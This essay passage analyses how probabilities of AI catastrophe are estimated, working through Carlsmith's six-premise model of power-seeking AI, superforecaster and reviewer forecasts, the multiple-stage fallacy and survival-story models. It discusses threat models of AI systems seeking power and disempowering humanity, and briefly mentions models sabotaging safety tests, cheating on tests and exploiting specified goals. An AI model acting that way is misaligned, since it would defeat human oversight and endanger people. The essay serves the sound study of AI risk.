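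Estimating the chance of AI catastrophe has the same difficulty. With two possibilities, catastrophe or none, indifference gives 50%. With three (no very powerful AI, powerful AI without catastrophe, and powerful AI with catastrophe), it gives 33%. AI Impacts offered its respondents five long-run outcomes, so indifference would put 20% on "extremely bad", more than twice the 9% that respondents gave on average. If someone breaks the path to disaster into six stages, as Carlsmith did, and gives each a 50% chance, the result is 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

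Defenders of the principle reply that it is a mistake to treat both ways of dividing the possibilities as equally neutral, and that for some problems they can find a better way. If the answer for the square must not depend on the units or on whether one measures length or area, each doubling of the side should get the same probability. The side can double twice, from 1 to 2 cm and from 2 to 4 cm, so the chance that it is between 1 and 2 cm is 1 in 2 whether one measures length or area. Harold Jeffreys, whose prior Freitas-Groff applied to inventions, helped develop this approach. But it requires a symmetry in the problem, and nobody has identified one among the possible futures of AI.

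Other philosophers conclude that a person who knows this little should not hold a single number as a prior, and that the prior can be a range instead. But evidence updates each value in the range just as it would a single prior. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 turns a prior of 0.1% to 10% into a posterior of 1% to 53%, and the range is exactly as wide in log odds as it was before.

### When shared evidence brings people together

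Many Bayesians accept that priors are partly arbitrary and argue that this matters less as evidence accumulates. Their argument is consistent with the derivation above, because the gap in probability can shrink even though the gap in odds never closes. Suppose two people start at 0.1% and 10%, and twenty independent findings come in, each twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The combined likelihood ratio is about a million, which raises their probabilities to 99.9% and 99.999%. The gap between them has shrunk from 9.9 percentage points to about 0.1, but their odds still differ by the original factor of 111. The probabilities converge because the evidence is strong enough to bring both close to 100%, where a large difference in odds is a tiny difference in probability.

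People can also learn about an unknown frequency from repeated events. Ann might expect a bent coin to land heads 10% of the time and Bob 90%, each as firmly as if they had already seen ten tosses. After 1,000 real tosses with 300 heads, Ann would expect 29.8% and Bob 30.6%.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out for two people who watch the same endless stream of data. The main condition, called absolute continuity, is that any event to which one person gives zero probability must also have zero probability for the other. If this holds in both directions, each person is certain that their forecasts of the whole future will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink towards zero. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem in 1982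 for hypotheses stated in a formal logical language, provided the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds.

The condition about impossibility is usually easy to meet for a coin with an unknown bias, but hard to meet for endless sequences in general. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* proves that two priors drawn at random, under a very broad definition of "random", have zero probability of merging even in their forecasts of the next observation. Almost always, one prior assigns probability one to a set of sequences to which the other assigns probability zero. People don't draw their priors at random, and a shared education probably makes their priors more compatible than this. Still, the result means that long-run agreement depends on some initial agreement.

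The theorems also give no deadline for agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two long-standing criticisms: the long run may be too long, and the proofs rely on a disputed rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities. For an AI catastrophe, the missing deadline is the more serious problem. Blackwell and Dubins do not require any particular event to recur, so their theorem can cover a sequence that contains one catastrophe or none. If 2100 passes without a catastrophe, everyone will agree that there was none by then, and if humanity goes extinct first, nobody will be left to agree. People have to decide what to do about AI before either outcome, with limited evidence.

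Ann's and Bob's estimates moved closer together because each toss gave them direct evidence of how often the coin lands heads. People cannot learn about a one-off event this way. When testers catch an AI model sabotaging a safety test, observers have to judge how probable that discovery would be in a world heading for catastrophe and in a world that is not. They cannot look up how often such discoveries came before AI catastrophes, because no AI catastrophe has happened. People can therefore come to agree on next year's benchmark scores, or on how often models cheat in tests, and still disagree widely about what these mean for the risk.

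### Why a prior of zero can never move

A probability of exactly 0% means odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who held that prior could watch AI systems seize power stations and armies without raising their probability of catastrophe. Evidence also can't lower a prior of exactly 100%. It can still change Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Evidence 999 times more probable if no catastrophe is coming would lower his estimate to 50%, just as equally strong evidence in the other direction would raise an estimate of 0.1% to 50%.

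Marc Andreessen's 0% may be a figure of speech, and some of the zeros in AI Impacts' survey may be rounded, but some people who forecast regularly also answer zero. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the forecasts on four extinction questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament were exactly zero. Superforecasters gave at least two-thirds of the zeros on each question.

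Some philosophers would forbid a probability of zero here under a rule called *regularity*, which requires a probability above zero for anything logically possible. The rule has a well-known counterexample. Someone who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely must give zero probability to the chance of heads being exactly 50%, since that is one point among infinitely many. The counterexample doesn't justify a zero for AI catastrophe, which is a broad class of events rather than a single point. Replacing the zero with one in a million would hardly change a forecaster's current view, but evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million could then raise the probability to 50%.

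## How multiplying stages produces an estimate

Someone who can't settle on a prior for the whole event can divide it into stages and estimate each one instead. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for one route to existential catastrophe, in which people build powerful AI systems, lose control of them and never regain it. More than thirty people have since put their own numbers into his model, so we can see which stages they disagree on and by how much.

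### Six premises and their product

The AI systems Carlsmith has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and those plans take account of what gaining or losing power over people would achieve. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His six premises, each assuming the earlier ones and all with a deadline of 2070, are:

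1. *Timelines* (65%). It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. *Incentives* (80%). There are strong incentives to build them.
3. *Alignment difficulty* (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. *High-impact failures* (65%). Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
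5. *Disempowerment* (40%). This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe* (95%). The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that two premises both hold is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this rule to each premise in turn gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

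The running total is 52% after the second premise, 21% after the third, 13.5% after the fourth and 5.4% after the fifth. Multiplying in this way doesn't require the premises to be independent, but each probability must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures, for instance, is high because he assumes that alignment is hard and that the incentives to build are strong. He reasons that some developers will then probably deploy systems that would seek power.

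He gave different reasons for his two 40% figures. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets, and he found the difficulty of that much harder to judge. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless the systems were actively hiding them. For the disempowerment figure, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause, which is far less severe than the whole species losing power. People might well respond effectively after a disaster of that size, though he thought the situation would be dire by then.

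These figures rested more on argument than on observation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals their designers specify, but no public example at that time of a misaligned AI system seeking power. Some of the researchers Hadshar interviewed said such observations were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

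Carlsmith treats 5% as a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, because it could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases. He also warns that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which probably affects his judgement in ways he can't fully correct.

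### How far each stage can move the result

Halving the probability of any stage halves the product. If Carlsmith had said 20% instead of 40% for disempowerment, or 47.5% instead of 95% for catastrophe, the result would have been 2.6% in either case. Increases are limited because no stage can exceed 100%. A stage at 95% can increase by a factor of only about 1.05, while one at 40% can increase by a factor of 2.5.

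| Stage | Carlsmith's figure | Result if this stage were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

A reader who thinks today's AI systems already meet the definition of APS can set the first stage to 100%, which raises the result from 5.1% to 7.9%. A reader who is instead convinced that alignment is very hard gets about 13%, and one who is also convinced that disempowerment would follow gets 32%.

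Changing several stages at once has a much larger effect. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. With six stages, a result of 1% requires an average of 46% per stage, and 40% requires an average of 86% (these are geometric means, which suit numbers that are multiplied). His own figures average 61%, so someone moderately more confident about each premise could get a total eight times his. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

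### What Carlsmith has said since

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10%, without specifying which stages he had changed. Setting the probabilities for both timelines and incentives to 100% would bring the product to only 9.9%. Faster AI progress therefore can't explain the whole revision unless it also affected a later stage or he gave more weight to routes outside the six premises.

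When Carlsmith announced a shorter version of the report in March 2023, he again put the risk above 10%, this time for permanent human disempowerment within his lifetime rather than by 2070. In an essay from the same year, he wrote that he now gave less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical than his explicit reasoning. He had expected in the abstract that language models would improve quickly, but at a gut level the new ones still surprised him. If this affected his estimate, part of the rise came from trusting his existing arguments more, rather than from new evidence about any particular stage.

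Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote then that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that working through the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligence had made him more pessimistic. "Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and he gave no time frame, so we can't tell from it how far his estimate has moved since 2022.

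### What the superforecasters answered

Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, asked 21 of them to review the report and give their own probabilities for its premises. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, supported the work with a $231,000 contract. The superforecasters first answered separately, in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could update their answers one last time in May 2023.

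The final medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The median for all six being true was 1%, but Carlsmith notes that the six medians multiply to only about 0.2%.

This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three forecasters each judge two stages. One says 90% and 20%, another says 20% and 90%, and the last says 20% for both. The median for each stage is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. The forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. If the last forecaster had said 90% for both stages, the medians would multiply to 81%, and the median product would still be 18%. The stage medians may not match the views of anyone on the panel, and multiplying them can give an estimate that is too low or too high.

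Carlsmith shared a public spreadsheet of the individual forecasts from September 2022. Eighteen of the 21 forecasters gave a figure for every stage and a single number for the total. For 13 of them, the total equals or nearly equals the product of their stage figures. The table lists the other five.

| Forecaster | Product of own stages | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
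| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Expert 10 answered under two definitions of strategic awareness, and the spreadsheet averages the two sets of answers, so the averages need not multiply to the average total. The gaps for experts 4 and 9 are harder to explain. Expert 4's stated chance of existential catastrophe, 5%, is higher than the 2.4% chance of $1 trillion of damage implied by the same expert's first four stages. Expert 4 may have estimated the later stages without assuming the earlier ones, since the figures for the last three stages, 7%, 5% and 6%, are all close to the stated total. Both experts may also have counted routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

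In September 2022, the mismatch between the medians was reversed. The stage medians multiplied to 0.9%, but the median stated total was 0.3%, and the median of the individual products was 0.14%. A single very low figure makes a forecaster's whole product very low but has little effect on the median for that stage, and forecasters gave their low figures at different stages. One gave 5% to timelines, another gave 5% to alignment difficulty, and a third gave 0.001% to high-impact failures. A fourth gave 0% to disempowerment, which makes the whole product zero.

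By May 2023, the product of the medians had fallen from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median total had risen from 0.3% to 1%. The group's membership had changed, and the spreadsheet has only medians for the later round, so it can't show why the two moved in opposite directions. The 1% better summarizes what the group believed, because it is the median of people's direct estimates of the total. The stage medians are more useful for finding where the group disagreed with Carlsmith.

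### Splitting the gap by stage

Dividing Carlsmith's product by the superforecasters' gives a ratio of about 25. This ratio is itself the product of six smaller ratios, one for each stage, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. (Stages multiply as probabilities, so these are logarithms of probabilities rather than of odds.)

| Stage | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Ratio | Log of ratio (base 10) |
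|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.41 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 | 1.39 |

The disempowerment stage contributes 0.90 of the 1.39, or 65% of the gap. High-impact failures contribute 30% and catastrophe 27%. These add up to more than 100% because the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three stages, which reduces the gap by 22%.

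Logarithms are useful here because the answer doesn't depend on the order in which the stages are compared, whereas in percentage points it does. Putting the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment into Carlsmith's model, with everything else unchanged, lowers his result from 5.1% to 0.6%, a drop of 4.5 points. If the other five figures have already been replaced, the same change lowers it from 1.7% to 0.2%, a drop of 1.5 points. In both cases the result falls by a factor of eight.

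Multiplying the first four stages gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and about 10% for the superforecasters, so they nearly agree on the chance that power-seeking AI causes more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. The superforecasters thought that hard-to-align systems were more likely to arrive but less likely to do this much damage, and the two differences almost cancel. After the fifth stage, the estimates are 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, so most of the disagreement is about whether people could still recover from such an expensive failure.

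Disempowerment remains important if the September 2022 medians are used instead of the final round's, accounting for 62% of a smaller gap. The catastrophe stage's share is less stable, at 12% in September and 27% in May. Carlsmith regards this last premise as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this premise with his 95% would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

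He lowered his own estimate only slightly after the exercise, because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he had already allowed for other thoughtful people being less worried. He still accepted the superforecasters' lower figures as evidence, since higher ones would have made him more confident.

### The same group on a different question

The superforecasters also answered a question that skipped the stages. They assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070 and estimated the probability that, by 2200, losing control of it will have driven humanity extinct or drastically curtailed humanity's potential. Their median was 6%.

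To compare this with the staged estimate, we need to remove the chance that the technology doesn't arrive by 2070. Dividing the stated total of 1% by the 80% for timelines gives about a 1.3% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. The same calculation for Carlsmith gives 7.9%. On this conditional scale, the superforecasters' 6% is close to Carlsmith's figure, but their question allowed an extra 130 years and required only loss of control and a ruined future, without specifying the steps in between. Because the deadline and the form of the question changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise from 1.3% to 6%.

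They also gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 40%, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, so both figures can be right, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4% for AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe by 2200. That is more than twice their total for the six premises, even though they thought AGI was less likely to arrive than APS systems.

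### The other reviewers

Before the superforecasters took part, Open Philanthropy asked academics and people working on AI for reviews. Carlsmith published twelve of them; a thirteenth reviewer, an economist who works on AI, declined to have the review made public in this form. The totals in the published reviews range from 0.00002%, or about 1 in 5 million, to more than 77%.

| Reviewer | Total by 2070 | Lowest stage |
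|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Alignment difficulty, 0.1% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Below 0.001% | Catastrophe, far below 0.1% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Alignment difficulty, 15% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Disempowerment, 20% |
| David Wallace | 2% | Timelines, 10% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | High-impact failures, 10% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | High-impact failures, 40% |
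| Neel Nanda | 9% | Incentives, 50% |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Disempowerment, 50% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Timelines, 65% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Alignment difficulty, 75% |
| Nate Soares | Above 77% | Timelines, 85% |

The median is just under 3%, below Carlsmith's original 5%, but the estimates are so far apart that the median is a poor guide to any one person's view. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the report, assigned probabilities to the six stages before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. He later thought his probability for the fourth stage was too low and raised his estimate to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and called it tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

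A product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so a high total requires a high figure at every stage. None of the three reviewers at 30% or above put any stage below 65%. Soares merged several of the premises and gave only three figures. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is higher than the 44% his stages multiply to, partly because he suspected that splitting the argument into many stages makes the answer too low. A low total can result mostly from one or two low stages. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and the same logarithmic split attributes nearly half of that gap to alignment difficulty and about a third to disempowerment. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all. The superforecasters also ended up below Carlsmith, but they were more worried than he was about alignment difficulty, so an argument that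 raised Thorstad's estimate might not raise theirs.

Two people can reach the same total from very different estimates for the individual stages. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave 2%. Wallace put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at 10%, and the chance of high-impact failures, if the earlier premises held, at 95%. The engineer put these at 90% and 10%. If both learned that APS systems had become feasible and left their other figures alone, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to 2.5%.

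## How the number and direction of stages change the estimate

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about the figures, but almost all of them used his six stages. He could have chosen three stages or twelve, and he could have listed what humanity needs in order to survive instead of what has to go wrong. These choices only describe the future, so they shouldn't affect how likely a catastrophe is, but they can affect the estimate because people judge the parts of an event differently depending on how it is divided.

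### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known warning about this is *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky traces mistakes of this kind to three errors.

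One error is failing to condition on the earlier stages. Someone who estimates the probability of stage five has to picture a world in which the first four have already happened, and that world may be very different from the one they expect. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise is less persuasive than living through it. A commenter under his post gives an example from cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. If freezing and storage went well when both had seemed unlikely to, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also reduce most of the remaining risks.

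Yudkowsky argues that people are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, especially if they have read about overconfidence, and that a sceptic can exploit this by adding stages to lower the overall estimate. The table shows the overall estimate when every stage gets the same probability.

| Figure for every stage | Three stages | Six stages | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
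| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

If disaster requires six stages and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of disaster is only 26%. At 90% per stage, it is still only 53%.

The remaining error is to ignore routes that skip a stage. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but according to the encyclopedia-style entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid one.

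The election is weaker evidence than it looks. Trump's success surprised many people, and one surprise can't show that 2% was a bad forecast. By March, traders also knew how large his lead was and who was left in the race, as well as that he had passed four stages. Part of the gap between 25% and 74% therefore reflects news that Silver could not have used.

Several readers also objected to the word "fallacy", since multiplying conditional probabilities is not a mistake in itself. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's long breakdown of the odds that cryonics works, and some commenters could not find the alleged errors in it. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, accepted that the three errors are "a way to screw up predictive modeling". Another reader quoted a participant in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, who recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages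 all the time.

### Carlsmith's answer

In his report, Carlsmith anticipated all three errors and conceded that his method might suffer from them. He also pointed out that using fewer premises, or guessing the total directly, can hide how many separate things have to happen. In an exchange with Soares, he gave the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who estimated that as a single event would probably overlook how much it requires. He thinks the skill lies in finding an argument's real divisions. If one underlying fact would make several stages likely together, such as Trump being an unusually good campaigner, that fact should be a premise.

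The shortest of the three reworked arguments in Carlsmith's appendix has three premises: developers can build the relevant AI systems by 2070 (65%), aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive (35%), and the misaligned ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5.1% he got from six premises. If his estimate were low mainly because the argument had many stages, the shorter version should have come out higher.

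But Carlsmith deliberately made the versions consistent, and he says he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to the three-stage or six-stage version. The closest thing to this is a pair of rough figures from one person. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares got 77% from three stages and then, estimating quickly, 69% from six. The six-stage figure is lower, as Yudkowsky would predict, and Soares thought both were too low.

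The appendix's other two versions are "positive", meaning that each premise is a way for things to turn out well. The 65% for timelines becomes a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems, the 80% for incentives becomes a 20% chance that there is little reason to, and so on. Any one of these good outcomes is enough for survival, and together they give about a 95% chance of it. Soares objected that this leaves the structure unchanged, and he is right. Every figure is 100% minus the original, so the calculation is equivalent. The positive version may help readers who find low probabilities more respectable than high ones, but it can't correct an error caused by multiplying too many stages.

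Carlsmith agrees that his premises give a lower bound because they miss routes that skip stages, but he doubts that these routes account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they accounted for half, his estimate would only double, to about 10%. He was more receptive to the complaint about conditioning, and told Soares he had considered revising his fifth premise because $1 trillion of damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had assumed.

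### What people do when someone splits an event

Psychologists have studied the effects of splitting since the 1970s. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how often each was the cause. The full diagram had six named causes and a branch for "all other problems", which received 7.8% on average. A second group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "other", so it should have received about 47%, but it received only 14%. Experienced mechanics did better but made the same error, giving 22% where the full diagram implied 44%. The researchers also found that presenting one branch as two made people consider it more important.

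Someone who estimates the risk from AI by listing routes to disaster will probably give too little weight to routes missing from the list, making the total too low. Listing ways to survive instead will probably make the estimate of disaster too high, for the same reason. In a chain of stages, people mostly neglect possibilities within each stage. For example, a reviewer who reads five arguments that alignment is hard and one that it is easy may give too little weight to reasons for optimism that nobody wrote down.

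Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and they judge a description by how much evidence it brings to mind:

probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Splitting a description into parts usually raises the probability people give it, because the parts remind them of cases they had overlooked. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the chance that a random death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of more than 90%. But splitting unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%, much further from the truth. Splitting raises the estimate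 for whichever side is divided into parts, whether or not that side is more likely.

For a list of routes, this means that every new named scenario tends to raise the total, even if it was always included in a broader one. For a chain, it matters which side of each stage gets the detail. Describing three ways in which deployed systems might seize power should raise the figure for that stage, and describing three ways in which people might stop them should lower it. (The examples have to be plausible. Later experiments by Steven Sloman and colleagues found that splitting an event into unlikely examples can make it seem less probable.)

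Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found a related effect in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions are about the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Splitting the probability evenly gives Sunday 50% in the first case and 14% in the second. People's answers leaned towards these figures, so the first wording got higher estimates. Fox and Robert Clemen later found that knowing more about a subject reduced the effect, but that leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible to it.

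Each stage in a chain is a yes-or-no question, so this effect should pull every answer towards 50%. That would lower the total for a chain of likely stages, which offers a mechanism for Yudkowsky's second error, but it would raise the total for a chain of unlikely ones. Suppose that people report a figure halfway, in log odds, between 50% and what they believe. Someone who believes 90% (odds of 9 to 1) will say 75% (3 to 1), and over six such stages the total falls from 53% to 18%. Someone who believes 10% will say 25%, and over six stages the total rises from one in a million to about 1 in 4,000.

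Carlsmith's chain has four stages above 50% and two at 40%. If his published figures had been pulled halfway to 50% in log-odds, his underlying beliefs would be roughly 78%, 94%, 31%, 78%, 31% and 99.7%. Those multiply to 5.3%, close to his published 5.1%, because raising the four high stages and lowering the two 40% stages nearly cancel out. A general reluctance to give extreme answers therefore can't explain why his estimate is so much lower than Soares's. To explain that gap, Carlsmith would have to be on the wrong side of 50% on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which is a substantive disagreement about AI.

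Evidence also suggests that people who don't split an event make the opposite mistake. When Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of bets, most preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. People seem to stay too close to the chance of a single draw, so they overestimate the chance that every draw succeeds and underestimate the chance that at least one does. Somebody who guesses the probability of AI catastrophe in one go could therefore guess too high if they picture it as a chain of steps, or too low if they picture it as many separate dangers.

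Whether splitting an estimate into parts improves accuracy depends on the task. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1975) found that it helped people to estimate obscure quantities, such as national sales of a product. Max Henrion and colleagues, in *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), found no gain in accuracy or calibration from splitting when people gave probability distributions for unknown quantities. In a 2001 review, Donald MacGregor recommended splitting for very uncertain quantities, but warned that multiplying the parts is especially risky when their errors are correlated. In all this work, the researchers could look up the right answers, which is not possible for AI catastrophe, so the results are only an indirect guide to Carlsmith's method.

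### When survival is what needs many steps

Soares's main complaint was that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires every stage to occur, not that he used six stages. If someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain gives each of *n* stages about 50%, catastrophe gets a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. Soares suggested breaking survival into stages instead. Suppose that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares did not endorse these figures, but used them to show that equally moderate answers lead to a very different total.

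Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. People might manage with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If there were a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition is missing, the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 46%. Ignoring that chance is the same error of skipped stages, but here it makes the estimate too pessimistic.

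Soares has since set out his view more fully, putting the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. For humanity to survive, he argues, world conditions must allow somebody to deploy AI safely, researchers must solve alignment in time, and the organisations involved must recognise a real solution and use it. Each of these contains several further requirements. He raises the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and accepts that the requirements are linked, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. He says that however many requirements he lists, his probability of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His pessimism therefore depends mostly on a single judgement about competence, which he supports by citing the response to Covid-19.

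Eli Lifland, whose own stages gave 30%, made a similar objection using board games. Experienced players look for positions from which they can expect to win, and he thinks people should look for the equivalent with AI, which is a stable state in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's stages lead a reader to consider whether a particular set of systems will go wrong, whereas Lifland's approach means considering whether every developer, including ones that don't exist yet, will avoid deploying such a system. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 40%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a stable state matters, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other risks, such as people misusing well-aligned AI or disasters unrelated to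 AI.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, questioned whether a low estimate is the cautious one. An estimate of 5% implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which he found strikingly high for a technology nobody understands well. He asked what the world would have to look like for that confidence to seem plausible. Another commenter answered that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" are not symmetrical when X is specific, because most specific things never happen. Carlsmith had a similar worry, writing that his whole argument felt like one very particular way for the future to go. Bensinger instead treated survival as the outcome that needs explaining. He expected catastrophe with more than 95% probability given just two conditions, that the first AI systems to match top scientists in several fields are as opaque as the models of 2020 and that the world order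 has not already changed drastically.

### Survival stories

Three philosophers have built a model around that explanation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
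- *Alignment*: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the barriers to catastrophe to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. A catastrophe happens only if every barrier fails. They look thousands of years ahead and count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so their results can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's figures for 2070.

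The paper estimates the risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. It does this for several hypothetical people.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
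| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance of success that the pessimist does, and ends up with a risk 6,561 times lower. Someone who gave each story between 5% and 25% would get a risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper puts the lower end at 24%, which seems to be a slip: four failures at 75% multiply to 32%.)

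Cappelen and colleagues use these examples to argue that it is hard to get the risk below 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will hold must accept a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk to 5% or less, they must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. Cappelen and colleagues think each of the four stories faces serious difficulties, because technical progress has been fast, a ban would need agreement from countries that gain by breaking it, powerful AI systems would have reasons to compete with people, and no safety method stays perfect for thousands of years.

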